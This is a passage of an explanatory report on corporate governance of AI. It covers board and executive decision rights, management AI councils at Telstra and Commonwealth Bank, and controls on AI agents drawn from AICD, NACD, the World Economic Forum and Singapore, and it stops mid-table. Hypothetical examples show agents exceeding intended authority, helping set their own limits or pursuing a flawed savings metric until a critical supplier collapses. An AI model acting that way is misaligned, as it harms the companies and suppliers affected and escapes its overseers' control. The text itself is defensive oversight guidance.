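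The institutes differ most clearly on who should approve the AI policy, which tells staff which systems they may use, under what rules, and which ones the company prohibits. AICD thinks an executive-level body can approve it, depending on the organisation's size and complexity, and that a senior manager should own it. Under King IV, the 2016 edition of South Africa's King code, the governing body was to approve the policy on technology and information and delegate its implementation to management. King V, the 2025 edition, addresses AI expressly and keeps the governance of data, information and technology with the governing body. A company could satisfy both approaches by having its board approve a short general technology policy and its executives approve the detailed rules for AI, which will need to change more often.

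Executives report to the board on AI, but guidance differs on who decides what they report. Carney and Davis have the board choose the measures and the frequency, after which management adds any measures it needs for its own purposes. AICD has the board and management decide together. Letting the board choose is safer if it knows enough to ask for the right measures, since executives have an interest in measures that make them look good. The frequency of reporting also varies. Westpac, a large Australian bank, updates its board on AI every quarter, whereas Telstra's board in 2024 heard about significant risks, including those from data and AI, twice a year.

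Executives also choose vendors. AICD says the board should understand the risks and oversee the due diligence, because a company remains accountable when a product it bought is at fault. Directors should find out how the company tested the product, where the vendor is based and who owns it, what happens if the system fails, and whether the contract requires the vendor to report incidents. The risk can come from a company several layers down the supply chain, such as the cloud company that hosts the vendor's model. A large purchase will reach the board under the ordinary spending limits, but a software update may add AI to a product the company already owns without a new purchase. AICD therefore suggested in 2024 that directors ask whether the company can refuse an update that conflicts with its AI policy.

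### The full board or a committee

It makes sense for the full board to decide strategy and risk appetite, because those decisions affect everything else the company does, but it is poorly placed to examine the details. A board that meets eight times a year and gives AI twenty minutes each time will spend less than three hours a year on it, and directors may learn little beyond what is in the chief executive's slides.

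AICD advised in 2024 that the board's risk committee is in many cases best placed to oversee AI, with operational matters left to management. Such a committee already knows the company's controls and has time to question the people who run them. AICD also warned that a company may fail to recognise AI's opportunities if it puts all oversight in a risk and compliance function. The same could happen on a board that relies on its risk committee, because the committee looks for risks. The full board remains responsible for oversight, whatever the committee does.

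A dedicated board committee on AI or technology can recruit members who know the subject and follow it closely. It suits a company whose business depends on AI. Most boards, though, would struggle to fill one with people who could add much, and the other directors might stop paying attention to AI and leave it to the committee. AICD advises against appointing an AI expert to the board as a substitute for developing the skills of management and the other directors. It suggests filling gaps in expertise through training, broader recruitment or an outside advisory committee. NACD's commission recommended that boards update their structures for overseeing technology, which leaves the choice of structure to each board.

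The charter of whichever body oversees AI should mention AI. Otherwise the audit committee may assume that the risk committee is dealing with a biased hiring tool, while the risk committee leaves it to whoever oversees staff.

### One accountable executive or several

The Human Technology Institute's publications differ on whether a single executive should be accountable for AI governance. In May 2026, Carney and Davis wrote that the board should ensure "single point accountability", held by the chief executive at a small organisation or by someone such as the chief operating officer or chief risk officer at a larger one. A month later, the institute and AICD wrote in a joint guide that most large organisations should have "a senior executive, or executives" accountable, and that a chief technology officer and chief information officer might share the role.

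Making a single executive responsible for AI gives the board one person to question and makes clear who should have acted. But it risks what AICD in 2024 called "guru-based governance", in which a company leaves AI to the one person who seems to understand it. Nobody can challenge her while she stays, and the company loses most of its AI knowledge if she resigns. Carney and Davis also say that no one person can manage AI governance alone.

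Sharing the role among several executives brings in more expertise, but it can easily become unclear who is responsible for what. AICD says responsibility for AI overlaps with cyber security, data governance and IT, and recommends written role statements, role maps and workshops in which staff work through a scenario to find out who would do what. A single executive seems the better default, because several people can still do the work under that executive, and it is easier to add advisers to a clear role than to establish afterwards which of three executives should have stopped a bad project.

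Accountability for the company's AI governance is also separate from accountability for each system. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, expects ownership of a system to run from design to decommissioning, and the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD) recommends this as a benchmark for every organisation. Telstra has a named owner for every AI system it introduces, according to its *Building Trust in the Age of AI*. iTnews' *Telstra creates standards to govern AI buying, use* reported that an earlier pilot helped the company identify one person ultimately accountable for each decision to buy, deploy or resell a vendor's AI.

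In a late-2025 survey, the Human Technology Institute asked corporate leaders which roles were primarily responsible for ensuring that AI systems operate safely, lawfully and responsibly. Respondents could give several answers.

| Role | Share naming it |
|---|---|
| Chief executive or managing director | 52.9% |
| Chief technology, information or data officer | 46.1% |
| Legal or compliance executive | 31.8% |
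| Risk executive | 23.4% |
| Board | 21.8% |

The shares add up to 176%, so respondents named nearly two roles each on average. Many companies evidently see more than one person as responsible, even when asked who is primarily responsible. The totals don't show which roles were named together. The first two add up to 99%, so anywhere from none to almost all of those who named the technology executive could also have named the chief executive. Small and medium-sized organisations were more likely to name the chief executive, while those with more than 200 staff most often named a technology executive, which suggests that some of the spread reflects company size.

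The overlap also doesn't show whether responsibility is muddled. A company might name two executives because the chief executive answers for results and the technology officer runs the controls, or because each thinks the other is in charge. The board's 21.8% doesn't mean that the remaining boards ignore AI, since AICD and Carney and Davis both give the day-to-day work of keeping systems safe to management. Some respondents who named the board may have been thinking of its ultimate accountability. Responsibility for safe operation isn't the same as a decision right, and the survey did not ask who could approve a system or shut one down.

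Other evidence suggests that much of the confusion is real. Spink and Davis cite the Responsible AI Index 2025, by the research firm Fifth Quadrant, in which 77% of organisations thought they could design and build AI responsibly, but only 25% had clearly assigned anyone responsibility for it. In the Human Technology Institute's survey, 21.7% of respondents reported having no AI governance systems or processes.

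### A management AI council

Below the board, many companies have set up an AI council or committee of managers. The estimated share varies with the sample. Gartner, a research firm, found in 2024 that 55% of 1,808 respondents worldwide had an AI board. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) found in 2025 that 39% of 670 organisations had an AI governance committee, and the Responsible AI Index found that 33% of 418 organisations in Australia had one. All three surveys probably overstate how common these committees are in the wider economy, because small businesses, which make up 98% of Australian companies, seldom have the staff for one.

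A council has lawyers, engineers, risk managers and business heads review a proposal together, so they find its weaknesses before the company has spent much on it. Spink and Davis recommend one for most organisations, particularly those investing heavily in AI, even if only for the first few years. They cite the IAPP's finding that organisations with such a committee had fewer problems developing AI systems. This is weak evidence that the committee was the cause, since organisations with larger governance programmes are also more likely to have a committee, and those programmes may account for most of the difference.

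ASIC reviewed 624 uses of AI at 23 financial firms in 2024 and found that the more mature firms had central, AI-specific committees. This is partly true by definition, because ASIC treated clear ownership of AI as a sign of maturity. Financial companies can still infer from the finding what ASIC is likely to look for.

Alternatively, a company can assign oversight of AI to an existing body, which avoids duplication and suits a company that uses only a few low-risk systems. Each body has its own weaknesses. A privacy team, for example, is used to impact assessments but may miss a biased model that breaks no privacy rule. Lawyers know the company's obligations but often need training in the technology. An IT department that installs a system has a conflict of interest if it also judges whether the system is safe. Spink and Davis have found that many companies rely on existing bodies simply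 because nobody decided otherwise, which they regard as a gap in governance. The Australian Taxation Office began with its existing risk and strategy committees and later added a dedicated committee for data and analytics.

Canteen, an Australian charity for young people affected by cancer, did something in between. It gave a management-led committee twelve months to set rules, clarify accountabilities and build AI oversight into the charity's ordinary governance, in consultation with staff and members. The fixed term is a sensible precaution because committees rarely choose to disband. Human Technology Institute's *Lighthouse Case Study* (2026) describes the charity's general approach as adapting existing functions rather than creating parallel ones.

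A council also needs defined powers. If one central council reviews every proposal, standards are consistent, but a queue soon forms and the members may know little about the business they are judging. If each business unit decides for itself, approval is quick and the deciders know their own customers and data, but standards diverge and senior executives lose track of AI use across the company. Large companies therefore often combine the two. A divisional head might approve a tool that transcribes meetings, while the central council reviews a tool that ranks job applicants. This works only if the company has one register of all its systems and a common test of risk, and if someone outside the team that built a system must also approve it.

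The name of such a body is a poor guide to its authority. Westpac's Executive AI Council brings the chief executive and the executive team together every month to watch developers and product owners demonstrate what they have built, so that executives understand AI better. It is deliberately not a risk or governance forum, although a director might reasonably assume from its name that it approves AI systems.

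### Commonwealth Bank and Telstra

Commonwealth Bank of Australia has put AI into its existing risk machinery and added specialist bodies where it saw a need. The board holds the chief executive and the executive leadership team accountable for AI risks and opportunities, according to AICD's summary of a paper the bank published in December 2025. AI counts as a material risk, so the bank's ordinary risk committees oversee it at both board and management level. Three kinds of management committee handle the detail:

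- Risk committees in the business units help to manage risk there and may review and evaluate AI models.
- The Model Risk Governance Committee oversees the bank's framework for model risk and supports the approval of AI models.
- The AI Risk Committee oversees the AI risk framework and offers challenge and advice on higher-risk uses.

A large bank has used statistical models in lending for decades, so it makes sense to extend the controls it already has. But one committee "supports" approval and another gives "challenge and advice", which leaves unclear who gives final approval to a high-risk system. It may well be an executive in the business, with the committees acting as a check. If so, the person who wants the system stays accountable for it, but the arrangement relies on her to listen to the committees.

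From 2019, Telstra required a separate Risk Council for AI and Data to review any system that might have more than a low impact on people. The council drew experts from legal, data, cyber security, privacy, risk, digital inclusion and communications, and usually met fortnightly. It could approve a proposal, recommend changes or escalate it to the Executive Data and AI Council, which included executives from every business function. According to Human Technology Institute's *Lighthouse Case Study* (2024), the risk council reported to the executive council every month on what it had approved, and significant risks went to the board's audit and risk committee, which briefed the full board.

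On paper this was a model arrangement, with clear levels and a path for difficult cases. Trouble came as AI spread through the company. The risk council was going over privacy and security questions that other teams had already examined, and there were doubts about whether it could cope with the growing number of proposals. It also took both half-formed ideas and nearly finished projects, so some meetings produced a wide-ranging discussion and no decision. Telstra replaced it with the AI Risk Oversight Council, and Human Technology Institute's *Lighthouse Case Study* (2026) sets out what changed:

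| | Risk Council for AI and Data | AI Risk Oversight Council |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Overlapped with privacy and cyber security reviews | AI-specific risks only; confirms that the other reviews have taken place |
| Membership | Seven areas of expertise | Adds people and culture, and consumer design |
| Process | Early ideas and final proposals together | Informal advice on early ideas; separate formal meetings for projects ready for sign-off |
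| Meetings | Fortnightly | Weekly |

Telstra also dropped its "medium impact" category, so every system now counts as either high or low impact, and only high-impact systems must go to the council. Staff classify their own proposals by answering yes-or-no questions in plain English. This saves a great deal of time, but it also means that employees in effect decide whether the council sees their projects. Some systems that would once have been "medium" presumably now go ahead without a council review. Telstra's AI risk team checks the low-impact entries each month and catches mistakes, though perhaps only after a system has been running for several weeks.

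The Human Technology Institute reports that the redesign has made Telstra's reviews faster and more predictable. Its account draws on Telstra's own experience and gives no figures for turnaround times or for problems the new council has missed. The reasons for the change are still persuasive, because they match the bottleneck that Spink and Davis predict when a single body reviews everything. Telstra is now going further for tools that staff build themselves. It is developing approved types of use, with set guardrails, so that staff can build within them without a new review each time. The council would then decide on a whole class of systems in advance.

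### An illustrative allocation

The table below shows how an invented company might divide these decisions, and is not a template from any of the institutes. The company is a manufacturer with 600 employees, a board with an audit and risk committee, and a chief operating officer who is accountable for AI governance. She chairs a small AI group that has members from legal, IT, risk and human resources. The group advises her, but she makes the decisions, so the board has one person to question.

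| Decision | Who proposes | Who decides | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic direction for AI | Chief executive | Board | Divisional heads and staff |
| AI risk appetite | Chief operating officer, after discussion with the audit and risk committee | Board | AI group and divisional heads |
| Governance framework | Chief operating officer | Board | All managers |
| High-risk use within the risk appetite | Divisional head | Chief operating officer, on the AI group's advice | Audit and risk committee, at its next meeting |
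| Use outside the risk appetite | Chief executive | Board | AI group |
| Low-risk use | Team manager | Divisional head | AI group, through the AI register |
| AI policy for staff | Head of legal | Chief operating officer | Audit and risk committee and all staff |
| Measures and frequency of board reports | Chief operating officer | Audit and risk committee | Full board |
| Choice of AI vendor | Purchasing department | Whoever has the spending authority, once the chief operating officer accepts the AI risks | Audit and risk committee, if the vendor would be hard to replace |

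Suppose the head of sales wants a chatbot to answer customers' warranty questions. Under the framework, any system that communicates with customers is high risk, so she cannot approve it herself even though it costs only $30,000 a year. The AI group's lawyer worries that the chatbot will promise repairs the warranty doesn't cover, and the chief operating officer approves a three-month trial in which it may quote the warranty but not interpret it. The audit and risk committee hears about the trial at its next meeting. If the head of sales later wants the chatbot to settle claims as well, she has to ask again, because nobody has authorised it to spend the company's money.

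## Setting limits on what agents may do

A company can settle what a single customer chatbot may do in one meeting, but a company with forty agents needs rules that apply to all of them. Those rules should follow from the risk appetite that the board has set, though deriving them takes work. If a board states that it has little appetite for harm to customers, an engineer still won't know whether a purchasing agent may email a supplier the company has never dealt with.

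Workable rules must specify who may give an agent authority, which decisions no agent may take, what limits apply to all other decisions, who may widen those limits, and who may revoke the authority. A delegation of authority already does this for a site manager. The directors' institutes have begun to write about agents specifically, but they say more about the limits than about who controls those limits.

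### Directors' institutes on agents

In December 2025 Garaca Djurdjevic (2025), in *Decoding agentic AI for time-poor directors*, an article on AICD's website, was still explaining to directors what the word "agent" meant. Six months later, in its 2026 guide, AICD listed three common controls for agents:

- a documented risk appetite for the tasks that agents can perform
- access controls that limit what agents can read, modify or action
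- logs that let someone audit what the agents did

These controls depend on one another. Suppose a manufacturer's board decides that agents may buy stocked parts from approved suppliers, but may not choose new suppliers. The IT team gives the purchasing agent an account that can create orders but cannot add a supplier to the system. If the agent tries to add one, the log records the attempt. The access control enforces the board's decision, so the company isn't relying on the model to follow a written instruction. Without that decision, the IT team would be deciding for itself what an agent may buy.

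AICD describes two features of agents that can increase risk. An agent that coordinates with other agents or systems may struggle with ambiguity, and each connection gives attackers another target. Agents can also run around the clock, so errors may compound before anyone notices them. An agent that confuses boxes of bolts with single bolts could place hundreds of bad orders overnight, while a clerk might place six before a colleague asks about them. A board that varies its risk appetite by technology might therefore let a model draft emails to suppliers, even if some are clumsy, but not let it send them.

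The guide also gives directors two red flags about agents: the company's risk framework and controls do not cover the risks of agents, or the company has adopted agents without rigorously identifying and controlling those risks. AICD suggests that directors ask management, "What controls are in place to manage agentic risks?" This is a reasonable opening question, but management could easily deflect it by truthfully answering "access controls and logging," which tells the board very little. A director would learn more by asking which of the company's agents can do the most without approval, and who agreed to that.

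AICD's guidance answers the five questions unevenly:

| Question | AICD's guidance |
|---|---|
| Who may grant an agent authority? | No rule for agents. A governance framework can cover the approval of high-risk AI systems in general. |
| What must never go to an agent? | No list. The company's documented risk appetite would have to supply one. |
| What limits apply? | Limits on tasks and on what agents can read, modify or action. |
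| Who may widen the limits? | No rule for agents. The company should review its AI roles, risks and controls regularly. |
| Who may revoke the authority? | No named role. The guide repeats the Australian government's advice that people should be able to intervene. |

The rule about who may widen an AI agent's limits matters at least as much as the rule about who sets them. Whoever approves the system also approves its authority on the day the company installs it. But three months later, an engineer may give the agent access to another database because a colleague asked, and nobody will think of this as approving a new system.

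Since the board is responsible for risk appetite, it should at least see the list of tasks that agents may do. AICD does not provide a sample list. Its checklist for small companies and charities does not mention agents, although those organisations are the least likely to have staff who could work out the rules.

NACD approaches agents from the audit committee's point of view. In *Ensuring Financial Integrity in an Agentic AI Workflow*, a signed article on NACD's website, Magee (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an agent posts a transaction that ends up in the company's financial statements, and the audit committee asks what happened, who authorised the agent's scope and whether any person reviewed the output. Magee writes that most management teams cannot reconstruct this trail. The article's key points recommend an audit trail with seven components, ranging from a register of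 models to a review of directors' liability insurance. They also recommend treating agents as a capital allocation decision, which would bring large deployments to the board.

In Magee's example, the audit committee rightly asks who authorised the agent's scope, but only after the transaction has reached the accounts. If the company wrote down the answer beforehand, the committee could check the transaction against it. Without that record, management will be tempted to name whoever is most closely involved in the problem.

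In NACD's general guide from 2025, Sandlin and colleagues recommend that boards request a map of the AI tools in use, the data each one can reach and how the company governs it. A board can hardly limit agents' access without knowing what access they already have. Sandlin and colleagues also warn against "circular governance", in which the people under oversight dictate its terms. Their warning is about reports to the board, but it applies equally to agents. A sales director whose bonus depends on how many customers an agent signs up should not decide how large a discount it may offer.

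New Zealand's contribution is *Agentic AI* (Sanatkumar, 2026), an opinion piece on the website of the country's Institute of Directors, which states that the views are not necessarily its own. Sanatkumar, a former Amazon and Expedia executive who sits on several company boards, compares agents to junior executives working at machine speed. She suggests that boards consider a dedicated risk and technology committee and new indicators of what agents are doing. The best companies she has seen started with customer service, where queries are repetitive and the risks are manageable, and then expanded with people still involved.

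The piece comes close to naming things that nobody should delegate. Sanatkumar approves of healthcare agents that handle administration without making clinical decisions, a clear line that a hospital's board could adopt. She warns most strongly about decentralised autonomous organisations, which run on automated contracts and votes by token holders and have no central leadership. Giving an agent tokens and decision rights in one would hand control to a system without human safeguards. Few ordinary companies will do this, but the warning applies wherever an agent could help set its own limits. She does not say who in a company should grant, widen or revoke an agent's authority.

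The World Economic Forum is more specific. Its playbook recommends that companies adopt "agent guidelines", a policy that the leadership endorses and applies to every deployment. Under the guidelines, each deployment needs a named owner for each of these tasks:

- defining the agent's role and scope
- granting and expanding its authority, based on risk
- assessing and accepting the risk
- supervising consequential events
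- approving material changes in its capability, access or context

This covers granting and widening authority, and it requires someone to approve any change in access, so the engineer would need approval for the extra database. The list has no separate entry for revoking authority, though the person who grants it is a natural choice to revoke it. It also does not specify whether "leadership" means the board or the executives. If the guidelines determine what an agent may commit the company to, the board should probably approve them, for the same reason it should approve the wider AI governance framework.

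The World Economic Forum's *Our Reports* lists a study of Asia, produced with the consultancy Accenture, that names three responsibilities as non-delegable: setting direction, exercising judgement and holding accountability. Directors will readily agree with these but find them hard to apply, because an agent that chooses between two suppliers is exercising something very like judgement. A useful prohibition names a specific action, such as dismissing an employee, opening a bank account or changing an agent's own permissions.

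### Whether the task needs an agent

The simplest way to limit an agent is to use ordinary software instead. Companies should check early whether a task meets the World Economic Forum's test for using an agent, which is that people can specify the goal but not the steps. Otherwise, they may install an agent where something simpler would be safer and easier to maintain.

At the manufacturer, a script can reorder bolts when the stock falls below 500, because the goal is clear and the steps are fixed. Tracing a late shipment also has a clear goal, which is to get a confirmed delivery date, but the next step depends on what the carrier says, so an agent may be suitable. "Improving relations with suppliers" has neither a clear goal nor fixed steps, so a person should keep that job or at least break it into smaller ones.

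The playbook describes several signs that an agent would be useful. The task may involve many steps that need continual coordination, and sometimes require revisiting an earlier decision. New information may change what the system should do next. The system may also have to choose among tools or decide when to hand the work to a person. The late shipment fits all of these. For example, if the carrier reports that the parts are stuck in customs, the agent should stop emailing the carrier and look for the missing import form.

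A company that uses an agent instead of a rule that a manager approved gives up certainty, so it should get a worthwhile benefit in return. The World Economic Forum recommends writing down the expected benefit before deployment so that the company can weigh it against the cost of governing the agent. Saving a purchasing clerk ten minutes a week probably doesn't justify a risk assessment, a named supervisor and a monthly review.

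Many jobs divide into a part that needs an agent and a part that doesn't. To handle a refund, for example, an agent could read the customer's complaint, look at the photographs and work out what went wrong. A script could then check the purchase date, apply a limit of $200 and make the payment. The agent would never have access to the payment system. This is often better than giving one agent the whole job and then trying to restrain it.

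An agent that passes the test suits the task, but the company may still have reason not to permit it. A board could set the goal of cutting wage costs by 5% within the law and leave the steps open, but it would be reckless to let an agent choose whom to dismiss. Somebody also has to apply the test, which may not happen now that employees can build agents themselves with simple tools. The World Economic Forum recommends bringing such an agent into the formal process once it interacts with company systems, operates across teams or takes consequential actions. A sales representative's agent can stay outside that process while it only tidies her own notes. When she connects it to the customer database, she is in effect granting authority to software, and someone should check whether she is entitled to do so.

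### Classifying the agent

If the task does need an agent, the company has to decide how tightly to control it. The World Economic Forum's 2025 white paper describes agents mainly by their purpose, role, autonomy, authority, predictability and operating context, so that people can compare them. The table describes two of the manufacturer's agents this way.

| Property | Meaning | Warranty chatbot | Purchasing agent |
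|---|---|---|---|
| Role | How broad a range of tasks it performs | Specialist | Specialist |
| Autonomy | How far it chooses its own steps | Low: it answers questions | High: it compares suppliers and plans orders |
| Authority | What it may do | Read and quote the warranty | Place orders up to $5,000 |
| Predictability | Whether the same input gives the same result | Fairly low, since wording varies | Low, since prices and plans vary |
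| Operating context | The use and the surroundings | Public, with customers who may be upset or dishonest | Approved suppliers, but changing prices and stock |

The two agents pose different risks. The chatbot can't spend money, but a wrong answer could mislead thousands of customers. The purchasing agent deals with fewer people but can commit the company to purchases. The manufacturer might therefore focus on testing the chatbot's answers and capping the purchasing agent's orders.

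Operating context also includes whose systems the agent interacts with. The World Economic Forum's playbook distinguishes between agents that work inside one organisation, agents from several organisations on a shared platform, and agents that interact across platforms with no central authority. In the last case, the manufacturer's purchasing agent might negotiate with a supplier's sales agent that has different spending limits and approval rules. The playbook acknowledges that it has no general method for resolving conflicts between such agents. Until one exists, a cautious board could keep its agents inside the company's own systems or require a person to confirm any deal.

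The classification is imprecise in places. The World Economic Forum rates a robot vacuum cleaner as deterministic, meaning that the same input gives the same output, but notes that it may take unspecified routes. For autonomy, the white paper gives examples of the two extremes but does not define the levels between them. It cites as a model the carmakers' standard scale, which has six levels from no automation to full automation. Without a similar scale for agents, one team may rate an agent "medium" and another may rate it "high". A company that wants consistent limits will have to write its own definitions.

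The World Economic Forum uses the ratings as inputs to a risk assessment rather than as limits in themselves. The assessment has five steps: define the context, identify the risks, analyse how likely and how serious they are, compare them with what the company will accept, and manage them. The company estimates the risk before controls and again after them. The board's risk appetite matters in the fourth step, and the Forum acknowledges in its white paper that setting clear thresholds and applying them consistently remains a central challenge.

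A board can make that step easier by stating its risk appetite in measurable terms. Suppose the manufacturer's board decides that no agent may commit more than $50,000 in a day without a person's approval. The risk team can turn this into a cap of $5,000 an order and ten orders a day. If the board had stated only a "moderate" appetite for purchasing risk, the risk team would have had to guess the limits, and the board could not have told whether the guess was right.

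When an agent's profile looks too risky, the company can reduce the agent's autonomy or authority, or confine a software agent to a sandbox, a test environment cut off from live systems. The World Economic Forum wants every agent, whatever its ratings, to be tested on non-production data, to have an audit log and a unique identifier, and to receive only the access its task requires, a principle known as least privilege.

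### Sorting actions by consequence and reversibility

A single agent can take both trivial and dangerous actions, so one rating for the whole agent is too coarse. The World Economic Forum recommends stricter limits on irreversible actions. It also recommends special treatment for "consequential events", which it defines as outputs with significant legal, financial, safety, security, ethical, reputational or customer impact. A $20,000 loss might close a small charity but go unnoticed at a bank, and the Forum does not define "significant", so each company has to set its own threshold.

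The manufacturer could sort its agents' actions like this:

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Minor consequences | Draft an order or file an invoice. The agent may act alone. | Send a routine delivery query. The agent may act alone, but only to known contacts. |
| Serious consequences | Change the prices on the company's website. A person approves the change first. | Pay a large sum into a new bank account. The agent may not do this at all. |

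The lower left cell is the easiest to misjudge, because a change that is easy to undo in the software can have effects that the company cannot undo. An employee can restore the old prices in seconds, but customers may have placed a thousand orders by then, and the company may have to honour them.

Reversibility also depends on time. A supplier may let the manufacturer cancel an order until the parts leave the warehouse. If the ordering system holds each of the agent's orders for two hours before sending it, the manufacturer can easily cancel a mistaken one. This does little harm for bolts that the factory needs next week, but it would be a poor rule for a part whose absence has stopped the production line.

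The check on what an agent may do has to happen outside the model. An agent that has misread a forecast and ordered 200,000 bolts will not classify the order as unusual, so an instruction to "ask a person about unusual orders" may fail when the company needs it. The World Economic Forum prefers deterministic controls at the system level, which are fixed rules that the surrounding software enforces. For example, the ordering system can refuse any order over $5,000, regardless of the model's output.

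Early projects should come from the top left of the grid. The World Economic Forum advises companies to begin with work where errors are minor and reversible and everyone can recognise a good result. Evidence from that work can later justify giving agents more authority. The company then records its decisions about a particular agent in that agent's ACAP, the written authorisation the Forum describes.

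### Singapore's framework

Singapore's government has written guidance on the same problem. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework is voluntary and has four main parts:

- Assess the risks and set bounds on them before deployment.
- Make people meaningfully accountable for what agents do.
- Use technical controls and processes throughout the agent's life.
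- Enable the people who use agents to use them responsibly.

The first part is the most relevant to limits. An organisation starts by choosing suitable uses, considering factors such as whether the agent can reach sensitive data, whether it can change records or only read them, and whether people can reverse its actions. It then gives the agent only the tools and data the task requires. It can also give the agent a set procedure to follow, and limit the damage from a failure by confining the agent or preparing a way to take it offline.

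The framework treats identity as part of these bounds. Each agent should have an identity that the organisation can trace to a responsible person, team or supervising agent, and an agent acting for an employee should not have more permission than the employee has. Under this rule, the manufacturer's site manager could not get round her $20,000 limit by asking an agent to buy the $400,000 press. The World Economic Forum has an equivalent rule for chains of agents, under which an agent that calls on another cannot pass on authority it does not hold, and the second agent may do only what both agents' authorisations allow.

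Singapore's framework gives much more help with restricting an agent's access in advance than AICD's guide, which has a single line on access controls. This is partly because Singapore's framework is for organisations that deploy agents and the teams that build them, while AICD's guide is for directors, who will not configure accounts themselves. A board could sensibly use AICD's guide to decide what to ask for and have management use Singapore's framework to provide it.

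The Australian and Singaporean approaches are closer than the documents suggest, because neither government's guidance makes these limits on agents compulsory. In both countries, a company's board still has to choose to adopt them. The World Economic Forum cites Singapore's framework for adjusting its expectations to the setting, particularly where no single party controls identity, authorisation and oversight.

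### Sharma's argument about objectives

Access limits are of little use if the agent has the wrong goal. In *From systems of record to systems of trust*, an article published on the World Economic Forum's website in April 2026, Sharma argues that boards are most exposed when the goal is wrong. The views are his, not the Forum's.

According to Sharma, boards are reallocating decision rights to autonomous systems while keeping governance models built for human judgement. This is a fair description of practice, since a buyer may still be listed on the organisation chart as making choices that an agent now makes. It is legally imprecise, however, because software probably cannot be a delegate and someone remains accountable for what it does.

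He gives boards three directives. They should build in "legible friction", defined points at which a high-stakes action waits for a person to authorise it. They should govern the objective the agent pursues, because nobody can review thousands of small decisions in real time. And they should accept that the company remains liable and that a named executive is responsible for the consequences of the agent's actions.

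The last directive fits AICD's recommendations on ownership of AI systems, though Sharma overstates part of the case for it. He writes that a company cannot buy an indemnity clause for an agent acting on its behalf, but a company can negotiate an indemnity from a supplier and recover some of its losses. It can't, however, end its own responsibility to an injured customer by referring them to the supplier.

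His second directive is that boards should audit the agent's "reward function", the formula that scores a model's behaviour during training. A company that buys an agent usually has no control over how the developer trained the model, but it does control the written goal, the measures it uses to judge success, and the constraints. A board or its executives can examine these instead, without needing to understand machine learning.

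Sharma thinks the real danger with autonomous agents is "hyper-competence applied to a flawed metric", and that they rarely fail by breaking down. In his example, a financial agent that optimises procurement renegotiates contracts at scale to extract small savings, until a critical supplier collapses and disrupts the supply chain. The agent has worked as designed, and he says a standard risk matrix would not have revealed the problem.

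Suppose a supplier sells the manufacturer $1 million of castings a year, which cost the supplier $940,000, and has no other large customer. The agent obtains three successive price cuts of 2%. Each saves about $20,000 a year and looks like good purchasing. After the third, the supplier's revenue is about $941,200 and its annual profit has fallen from $60,000 to roughly $1,200. One broken furnace could now put the supplier out of business and leave the manufacturer without castings.

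None of the usual limits would have stopped this. The agent stayed below its spending cap because it was reducing spending. It dealt only with an approved supplier and had no more access than it needed. A pause point might not have helped either, because a manager who saw the cuts one at a time would probably have approved them all. To this extent, Sharma is right that boards should look at the objective as well as the actions.

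But the example doesn't show that this is the main danger. It is hypothetical, and he cites no incident data showing that flawed measures have caused more harm than errors, security failures or unclear instructions. AICD warns about misread goals and mistakes, and the World Economic Forum's white paper also lists gradual changes in behaviour, misuse of tools and coordination failures between agents. If an agent orders 200,000 bolts by accident, its objective isn't flawed, and a spending cap would catch the order.

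A human buyer with a bonus for savings might also squeeze the same supplier, which is why experienced purchasing departments monitor the health of suppliers they can't easily replace. A risk matrix that included the loss of a critical supplier would have covered the outcome, even if it didn't cover the cause. An agent, however, works faster and deals with more suppliers. A buyer might renegotiate with twenty suppliers a year and learn that one was struggling, while an agent might renegotiate with two thousand and have no reason to treat that information as important.

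The claim is better read as a warning about a danger that access controls miss. For the castings, the manufacturer could change the goal from "lowest price" to "lowest price from suppliers that can keep delivering". That goal is sensible but vague, so it also needs rules that software can enforce: no more than one price cut per supplier per year, and no renegotiation with a sole supplier unless a person agrees. A company can easily forget to limit the total effect of many small actions, because each one looks harmless when the company sorts it by consequence.

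Sharma also proposes three exercises that boards could start immediately: having management find the agents that staff have built informally, checking whether directors' and officers' insurance covers negligence involving autonomous AI, and holding a "synthetic subpoena" drill. In the drill, management defends one high-stakes decision by an agent as though a court had demanded an explanation. If management can't trace the decision to defined objectives and human intent, Sharma thinks the company should not be running the system.

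The drill is the most useful of these, although it is hard to reconcile with his claim that nobody can audit systems at machine speed after the event. A company can audit them afterwards if it has kept the records, but it can't rely on that audit to prevent the damage. In the castings example, a drill held after the second price cut would have led management back to an instruction to minimise cost, and a director might then have asked what happens when the supplier can't lower its price any further.

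## Authorising one agent: the World Economic Forum's profile step by step

The ACAP is the written authorisation at the centre of the World Economic Forum's playbook. It records who authorised an agent and for what. Each ACAP covers a single workflow, so a manufacturer that used the same agent to buy bolts and to chase late deliveries would need two.

AI developers already publish documents about their systems. A model card covers a model's training data, test results and known limitations. A system card covers the application around the model, and an agent card covers an agent's tools, memory and interfaces. The World Economic Forum (2025) likens the agent card to a résumé. A résumé shows what a candidate can do, but her employer sets her spending limit. The ACAP incorporates the agent card and adds what the company allows the agent to do.

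### Who exercises the five decision rights

The World Economic Forum requires a named owner for each of its five decisions and describes the functions that typically make them. The right-hand column applies this to the manufacturer's purchasing agent.

| Decision right | Usual function | At the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the agent's role and scope | Deployment owner | Head of purchasing |
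| Granting and expanding its authority | Risk owner, with risk, compliance and legal staff | Chief operating officer |
| Assessing and accepting the risk | Risk owner | Chief operating officer |
| Supervising consequential events | Human supervisors | The buyer on duty |
| Approving material changes | Governance or risk team, with the deployment owner | Chief operating officer, at the head of purchasing's request |

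The deployment owner is accountable for the agent's results in the workflow, while the risk owner approves the first grant of authority and any later expansion. Keeping the two roles apart makes sense, since a head of purchasing who wants the savings may play down the risk. The playbook does not expressly require two different people, but it does tell companies to settle in advance what happens when the risk owner disagrees with the operations owner, who supervises the live agent day to day. At the manufacturer, the chief executive could resolve such a disagreement.

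Other functions contribute without holding any of the five rights. Engineers build the controls, and human resources staff handle training and incentives. Subject matter experts, who here would be experienced buyers, define acceptable work, which gives them more influence than the table shows. If they decide that a delivery two days early is not an error, the agent's error rate falls, and it may qualify for wider authority sooner.

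### The seven sections

The ACAP has seven sections, and the World Economic Forum assigns each a primary owner.

| Section | What the company records | Primary owner before release |
|---|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | Mission, tasks in and out of scope, triggers for escalation, deployment owner | Deployment owner |
| B. Operating context | Workflow, users, systems, types of data, jurisdictions | Deployment owner, with IT and data governance |
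| C. Authority and consequential events | What the agent may do alone, what needs approval and what it may never do | Deployment owner, with risk and compliance |
| D. Controls and enforcement | How the software enforces each limit | Engineering |
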